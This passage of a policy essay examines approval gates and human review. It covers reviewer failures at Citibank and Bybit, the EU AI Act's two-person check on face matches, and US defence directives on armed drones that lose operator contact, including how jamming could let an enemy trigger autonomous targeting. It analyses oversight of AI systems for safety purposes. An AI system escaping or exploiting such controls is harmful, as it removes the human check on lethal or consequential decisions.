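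Citibank noticed the error the next day. Some lenders returned about $385 million, according to LexBlog, but ten investment managers refused to return about $500 million. A trial judge ruled in 2021 that they could keep it. The appeals court overturned that judgment in September 2022, because the managers had notice of the mistake and their clients weren't yet entitled to repayment.

The cost of the wrongful approval therefore depended on a legal question that took two years to settle. A company's estimate of *L*, the loss from a harmful action, would vary widely depending on whether it used the amount Citibank sent, the amount lenders refused to return or the amount the bank finally lost. Headlines tend to use the amount sent, which makes strict approval rules look more valuable than they may be.

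### What the signers saw at Bybit

The Bybit signers had less chance of catching their mistake. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from a wallet that released funds only after several people had signed. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea.

The signers thought they were approving a routine transfer between the company's own wallets, because the thieves had tampered with the software that displayed it. The transaction they signed gave the thieves control of the wallet.

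Bybit required more than one approval and got them from different people. But each signer relied on the same falsified display, so their approvals weren't independent evidence that the transfer was safe. Matching the approval to the exact action, as Fatmi's permits do, wouldn't have prevented this by itself, because the software carried out exactly what the signers had signed, which was different from what the display showed them.

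More signers would have added little protection at the usual error rates. A harmful request with a convincing false display looks like a sound one, so each reviewer approves it 95% of the time. Three reviewers all approve it 86% of the time, and in the other 14% of cases at least one of them happens to refuse a request that looks sound.

Suppose one of the three checks the real transaction on a separate device, using software the attackers don't control. If that person approves 20% of harmful requests, only 18% get all three approvals. It would take 34 people looking at the false display to do as well. The separate device must also show the transaction in terms its user can understand, or that person will be signing a string of code they can't interpret.

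An automatic rule could also help. Companies routinely move money between their own wallets, but they should very rarely change who controls a wallet. Software that examines the underlying instruction can hold changes of control for much slower review, whatever the signers' screen shows.

### How much incident reports can prove

These incidents had different weaknesses, so the same remedy wouldn't suit them all.

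| Incident | Was a second approval required? | Was it independent? | Did approvers see the true action? | Most promising remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Cost Explorer | Normally, but not for this engineer, according to the Financial Times | There was no second approver | Unknown | Narrower permissions and an enforced second approval |
| Amazon retail, 5 March | A formal process existed, but the change skipped it | No formal review took place | Unknown | A process that engineers can't skip |
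| Citibank | Yes, by three people in total | No, they shared a false belief | They saw the settings but misunderstood them | A screen showing how much money will leave the bank |
| Bybit | Yes, by several signers | No, they shared a false display | No | A separate way to inspect the transaction |

The last column is a judgement about what each failure suggests. Nobody has rerun these incidents with the remedy in place.

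Incident reports such as those on Citibank and Bybit can't show that extra approvers are useless, because the reports omit the harmful requests that reviewers stopped. Three independent reviewers with our usual error rates would approve 0.8% of harmful requests, or one in 125. If a bank's staff attempted 125 bad payments over several years, its reviewers would stop about 124 of them, and the public would hear only about the other one. News reports of that payment would look the same as reports of the first bad payment at a bank whose reviewers stopped nothing.

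For the same reason, we can't infer that approvers' errors were correlated just because all of them were wrong. If a gate requires three approvals, a mistake gets through only when all three people miss it, whether or not their errors are independent. The stronger evidence of correlation is that the court found all three Citibank approvers held the same mistaken belief, and that every Bybit signer depended on the same compromised display.

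Many incidents never become public. The Stack reports that only about one AWS incident a year gets a full public post-mortem. Failures are more likely to become public when they are large, end up in court or embarrass somebody, and this is rarely true of wrongful refusals.

The people describing an incident may also have reasons to favour one explanation. Amazon sells AI coding tools, so it benefits if the public blames access controls. Some of its employees disliked the company's push to use those tools and may have been readier to blame AI. The Financial Times reported that an internal document for the March meeting listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor, but somebody deleted the line before the meeting. The deletion could have been a cover-up or the correction of a mistake. Amazon points out that the newspaper corrected some of its initial claims.

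Court findings are better evidence, because witnesses testify under oath and the other side can challenge their testimony. There was little dispute over the facts in the Citibank case. But the judges had to decide who should keep the money, so they had no reason to measure how often the six-eye procedure worked.

A rule introduced after an incident is weak evidence about what would have prevented it. Companies often need to be seen to respond, and another approval is easy to announce. Any improvement afterward may also be luck. Amazon's reported rule followed an unusually bad week, so the next few weeks would probably have been better anyway. If such a site averages two severe outages every 90 days, occurring at random, it has a 14% chance of having none in a given 90-day period even if nothing changes.

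Amazon could have learned more by introducing the second reviewer on a random half of the 335 systems first and on the rest 90 days later. Severe outages are too rare for a useful comparison over that period, but the company could have compared smaller faults, delays and the number of harmful changes that reviewers stopped. It would have had to leave some important systems with one reviewer for longer, which is hard to defend just after losing millions of orders. Even without a trial, it could have asked each second reviewer to record any fault the first had missed.

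## Legal and military rules on second reviewers and lost contact

Amazon and Citibank wrote their own approval rules, but governments write the rules for some AI systems. European Union law will require two people to confirm certain face matches before anyone acts on them. A US military directive used to specify what an armed drone could do after losing contact with its operator, and its replacement handles the problem differently.

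### Which identifications need two people

The EU AI Act sets out the two-person rule in the fifth paragraph of its article on human oversight, reproduced in full in the European Commission's *Article 14*. The rule covers remote biometric identification, meaning software that identifies people without their active involvement, usually at a distance, by comparing their faces, voices or other traits with a database. The organisation using the software may not act or make a decision based on an identification unless that identification has been "separately verified and confirmed by at least two natural persons".

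Whether the rule applies depends on how the system identifies someone, not on the stakes. The European Commission's *Biometrics* gives two examples from football stadiums. A club that compares footage of an incident with a database to find out who was responsible is using remote identification. Using a camera at the entrance to check arriving fans against a list of banned people doesn't count, because the fans actively step in front of the camera. A club might therefore need two people to confirm a match before banning a fan, but no confirmation under this rule before turning the same fan away at the gate.

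The two-person rule doesn't apply yet. The Act's duties for such systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them without changing the rule's wording. The new date for biometric identification and the other uses in the same list is 2 December 2027. The National Law Review's summary of the change also gives a date of 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. There is therefore no record of how well the rule works in practice, and there won't be one for at least a year.

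### One match, two reviewers

Suppose someone throws a flare during a match. The club's software compares a frame of the footage with photographs of season-ticket holders and identifies a man called Karl. An employee, Petra, compares the two faces and confirms the identification. The club also needs an answer from her colleague Jonas.

| Jonas's response | Can the club act on the match? | What the text leaves open |
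|---|---|---|
| Confirms | Yes | Whether he may see Petra's answer first |
| Doesn't answer | No | How long the match can stay pending, and who may replace him |
| Disagrees | No | Whether a third person can supply the missing confirmation |

If Jonas doesn't answer, the rule fails closed. It sets no deadline or escalation path, so the club could leave the match pending all season.

Disagreement between reviewers is harder to resolve. "At least two" sets the minimum number of confirmations but doesn't limit how many people the club may ask. Read literally, the wording would let a third employee outvote Jonas. Like any 2-of-3 quorum, that would let through more false matches than giving each reviewer a veto, and a club that kept asking until somebody agreed would accept even more. A court might hold that a match isn't verified once a competent reviewer has rejected it, but the wording doesn't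 settle this.

"Separately" is also vague. It must at least mean that Petra can't answer for both of them, but it doesn't clearly require the club to hide her verdict from Jonas, so a check as weak as the ones observers saw in the Sydney hospital might comply.

The Act's recitals explain its provisions and guide courts but aren't binding. Recital 73 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) allows the two people to come from the same organisation and to include the person operating the system. It adds that automatically recording the two verifications in the system's log could be enough. The rule therefore requires a quorum but not separation of duties, so Petra counts as one of the two even if she ran the search herself and is eager to find a culprit.

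Both reviewers must have "the necessary competence, training and authority". Authority presumably includes the power to reject a match that a manager wants to use. The article sets no test of competence, so the club might argue that a half-day course is enough. A second AI system can't take Jonas's place, because both reviewers must be human.

The club can still act on other evidence. For example, it can ban Karl if a steward saw him throw the flare. It is less clear whether the club may use the unconfirmed match to look up Karl's seat and check whether the flare came from there. Looking up the seat is arguably an action based on the identification, but the seat number could be better evidence than a blurred face, and it might clear him.

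The law also lets the software's maker either build the check into the product or specify a procedure for the club to follow. Only a built-in check is sure to be an approval gate, because a written procedure works only if the club's staff follow it.

### Would the second person catch a false match?

The rule seems to rely on people being better at comparing strangers' faces than they are. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) studied a system that screens passport applications for fraud. The software searched a large database of passport photographs and listed the faces most similar to an applicant's. Participants then decided whether any of them showed the same person.

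Students made errors on more than half of the lists for adults and more than 60% of those for children. Passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better than students. Specially trained facial examiners outperformed both groups by 20 percentage points. These figures combine false matches with failures to spot the right face, so they don't directly measure how often Petra would wrongly accuse Karl. But they suggest that years of experience with the software shouldn't count as competence.

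The study also shows why two reviewers may make the same mistake. The software picks the faces that most resemble the target, so the false matches it sends for review are mostly lookalikes. A lookalike who fools Petra has a good chance of fooling Jonas too.

*Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips and colleagues, 2018) tested whether combining several people's judgements helps. The study gave 184 people 20 difficult pairs of photographs, 12 of the same person and eight of different people. Participants rated each pair from +3 (sure it was the same person) to −3 (sure it was not). The score below is the chance that a participant rates a randomly chosen matching pair above a randomly chosen non-matching pair. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgement.

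| Group | Participants | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic facial examiners | 57 | 0.93 |
| Facial reviewers, who make quicker comparisons at work | 30 | 0.87 |
| Super-recognisers, people with unusual natural ability | 13 | 0.83 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 |
| Best algorithm | – | 0.96 |

Averaging several people's ratings improved accuracy, but one examiner combined with the best algorithm did better than two examiners together. Even so, a club with good software may still need a second reviewer. The algorithm in the experiment rated every pair, whereas the stadium's software has already accepted every match that Petra sees, so it can't help her recognise its mistakes.

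Averaging also differs from requiring two confirmations. If Petra rates the match +3 and Jonas rates it −1, the average is +1, which leans towards a match. Under the EU rule, the club can't act because Jonas hasn't confirmed the match. Requiring both to agree should prevent more false matches than averaging, but it also discards more genuine ones.

The gap between examiners and students suggests that reviewers' skill may matter more than their number. Examiners gave the most confident rating, +3, to about 1% of the pairs that showed different people, while students gave it to about 7%. Two students with independent errors would both make this mistake about 0.5% of the time. If their errors had a correlation of 0.3, they would both make it 2.4% of the time, more often than one examiner. The comparison favors the examiners, who had up to three months and could use their usual tools.

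Neither study tested the EU's procedure, so any estimate of its effect needs assumptions. Suppose the club's software produces 200 matches a season, 50 of them false. Suppose also that each reviewer accepts 40% of the false matches and rejects 25% of the genuine ones, and that the reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.3.

| Reviewers | Innocent fans banned | Offenders missed |
|---|---|---|
| One | 20 | 38 |
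| Two, both confirming | 12 | 57 |

The second reviewer saves eight innocent fans from a ban but lets about 20 more offenders escape one. Many people would accept that trade to avoid punishing someone for another person's act. But the benefit disappears if sharing the work makes the reviewers less careful, and each accepts 57% of false matches instead of 40%.

A regulator would have trouble telling these situations apart. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that clear standards for "effective" oversight are still difficult to define and that compliance tests will be complex. The log records that two people pressed "confirm", but not whether either of them compared the faces. Planted false matches would test whether they did, but the article doesn't require them.

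### Police, borders and emergencies

The two-person requirement doesn't apply to systems for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. A police force that is short of staff therefore can't exempt itself, but a parliament could pass a law exempting every force in the country.

A false match can do the most damage in these fields, since it may lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry. Under the cost rule, that greater harm is a reason to require more approvals. The exemption therefore has to be justified by the harm that delay would cause, for example when a border post has one trained officer at night and a suspect is about to leave. That justification is much weaker when an investigator is reviewing last month's footage.

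The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the two-person check as a condition for police use of live face recognition in public places, but the check is required only where no law has applied the exemption. Either way, a court or an independent authority must authorise each use, and the police can't base a decision that harms someone's legal position solely on the system's output.

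In an emergency, the police may start the search before they have authorisation, but they must request it within 24 hours. This deadline applies only to the request and doesn't limit how long the authority can take to answer.

Private organisations don't have the exemption, although some of them face emergencies too. Suppose a hospital's cameras appear to identify a missing dementia patient near a railway line at 3 a.m., when one guard is on duty. Sending the guard to look seems to be an action based on the identification, so two people would first have to confirm it. A sensible hospital would send the guard anyway as part of a general search, and it could arrange for trained staff elsewhere to confirm matches remotely. But the rule seems meant to prevent wrongful accusations, and it is poorly suited to cases where a false match would only send a guard on a short walk.

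### A drone that loses contact

Military planners have to assume that an enemy will try to jam the radio link, which could make approval impossible halfway through an operation. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2012) had a rule for this that applied to semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles. Semi-autonomous weapons are meant to attack only targets an operator has selected, though they may track those targets and time the shot themselves.

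Designers had to make sure that, if communications failed or became unreliable, the weapon would not choose and attack any target that an authorised operator hadn't already selected. The rule didn't require the weapon to abandon targets the operator had already selected.

Suppose an operator selects a missile launcher at 14:00, the link fails at 14:05, and the drone reaches the launcher at 14:25. The drone may attack that launcher, but it must not attack a second one parked nearby. If the operator had selected a specific group, such as a particular column of tanks, the drone could attack the tanks in that column. Selecting every tank of a certain model wouldn't count, because a type of target isn't a specific group.

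An approval can go stale during the 20 minutes without contact. If a bus full of civilians stops beside the launcher at 14:20, the operator may see it on another camera but can't call off the attack. The directive partly addressed this problem with a general requirement that weapons complete an attack within a time that matched the operator's intentions, or else stop or seek further instructions. With the link down, a weapon that ran out of time could only stop. But if the operator had allowed half an hour, the lost-link rule would not have protected the bus.

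### What the 2023 directive changed

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) cancelled the earlier directive and omits its sentence about lost communications. Other provisions keep some of that sentence's effect.

| After losing contact | 2012 directive | 2023 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking a target the operator selected | Allowed within the intended time | Allowed within the intended time and area |
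| A semi-autonomous drone choosing a new target | The design must prevent it | A drone designed to do this counts as autonomous and normally needs senior approval |
| Being unable to finish within the limits | Stop or get further instructions | Stop or get further instructions |

The limit on area helps with stale approvals. If the launcher drives out of the area the operator had in mind, the drone has to stop even though it is the right target. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, writes in *NOTEWORTHY* (2023) that the new wording rules out autonomous weapons with no bounds in time or geography.

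The second row of the table marks a real change. The old sentence told designers what a semi-autonomous drone must not do. Under the new directive, they can propose a drone that starts choosing its own targets when the link fails, and senior officials decide whether to allow it. (The 2012 directive also had a review process for autonomous weapons, so even then the ban wasn't absolute.)

The senior approval requires a 3-of-3 quorum. Before development, the approvers are the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before the weapon enters service, a second 3-of-3 approval is required, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering. These officials approve a type of weapon and its intended use, not each attack, so none of them will be monitoring a particular drone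 when it loses contact. In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the whole review.

Some weapons are exempt from this review. They include autonomous weapons that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks, as long as an operator supervises them and they target equipment rather than people. Scharre points out that the 2012 exemption required people to be in the same place as the weapon, where they could shut it down by hand. The 2023 version covers weapons that operators supervise over a network. An operator many miles away can't shut the weapon down by hand, and may have no way to intervene if the link fails.

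Human Rights Watch (2023) argued that the new directive kept many of the old policy's weaknesses. It noted that the Pentagon itself lists degraded communications, jamming and spoofing among possible causes of failure.

An update may soon replace the 2023 text, which the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed as the latest version in March 2026. On 5 June, a presidential memorandum gave the secretary of defense 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending in late July, and no published replacement was known by early December.

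### When holding fire costs lives

The military objection to fail-closed weapons is that an enemy can exploit them. If every weapon stops when it loses contact, a cheap jammer can disarm an expensive fleet, and soldiers relying on its protection may die. Some attacks also arrive too fast for anyone to approve each shot. Similarly, under the 2023 directive's definition of failure, reducing failures means bringing unintended attacks down to an acceptable level while still completing the mission, not "never engaging targets".

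The objection is strongest for defence. Suppose a ship has lost contact with the supervisor of its defensive weapon, and something that looks like a missile is approaching. Failing to shoot down a real missile would kill 40 of the crew, while shooting down an airliner by mistake would kill 150 people. By the same rule as before, firing kills fewer people on average as long as fewer than 21% of such objects are harmless.

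Waiting usually does less harm when the weapon is an attack drone. If postponing a strike leads to one death on average and hitting the wrong target leads to ten, the drone should fire only if fewer than 9% of its targets would be mistakes. This calculation leaves out the law, which doesn't let an attacker weigh civilian lives against soldiers' lives so simply, but it helps explain why the directive is more lenient towards weapons that defend crews against sudden attacks.

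Jamming is also a reason not to let a drone choose its own targets when the link fails, because an enemy who can jam the link then controls when the drone starts choosing. The enemy can set out decoys or park beside a hospital, then jam the link so that no operator can correct the drone's mistake. The attacker who sends a request when the reviewer is asleep uses the same tactic. The 2012 rule was a reasonable compromise because it let the drone finish a mission that a person had approved, without letting the enemy trigger new attacks.

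Pentagon policy seems to be moving towards more autonomy. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes an April 2026 targeting doctrine, which states that the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas. An official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

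The department has also tried to limit delays without treating silence as consent. *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, describes a recent memorandum on weapons that shoot down drones. The memorandum requires officials to treat slow approvals as an operational risk and to give every approval step a named owner, a deadline and an escalation path. If an official hasn't acted within 30 days, the requester notifies the office of the secretary, and the request remains unapproved. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported that the department reissued the memorandum in November. These approvals concern whether a unit may use such a weapon at all, not an AI system's choice of target, but an approval gate for AI decisions could escalate overdue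 requests in the same way.

Officials who deny a request under the memorandum must send written reasons to a central task force, but the announcement mentions no such duty for those who approve. The extra work of denying a request may encourage wrongful approvals, as extra work did in the experiment by Beck and colleagues.

There is little public evidence on whether weapons behave as the directive requires after losing contact. The directive calls for realistic testing, including against enemy countermeasures, but that requirement doesn't show how the weapons perform. The closest outside check concerned different guidance, a 2021 memo on responsible AI. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the US Government Accountability Office surveyed officials on ten military AI projects. Four said that their project's requirements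 weren't aligned with the memo's principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use. Without monitoring, the department might not learn what a weapon did while it was out of contact.
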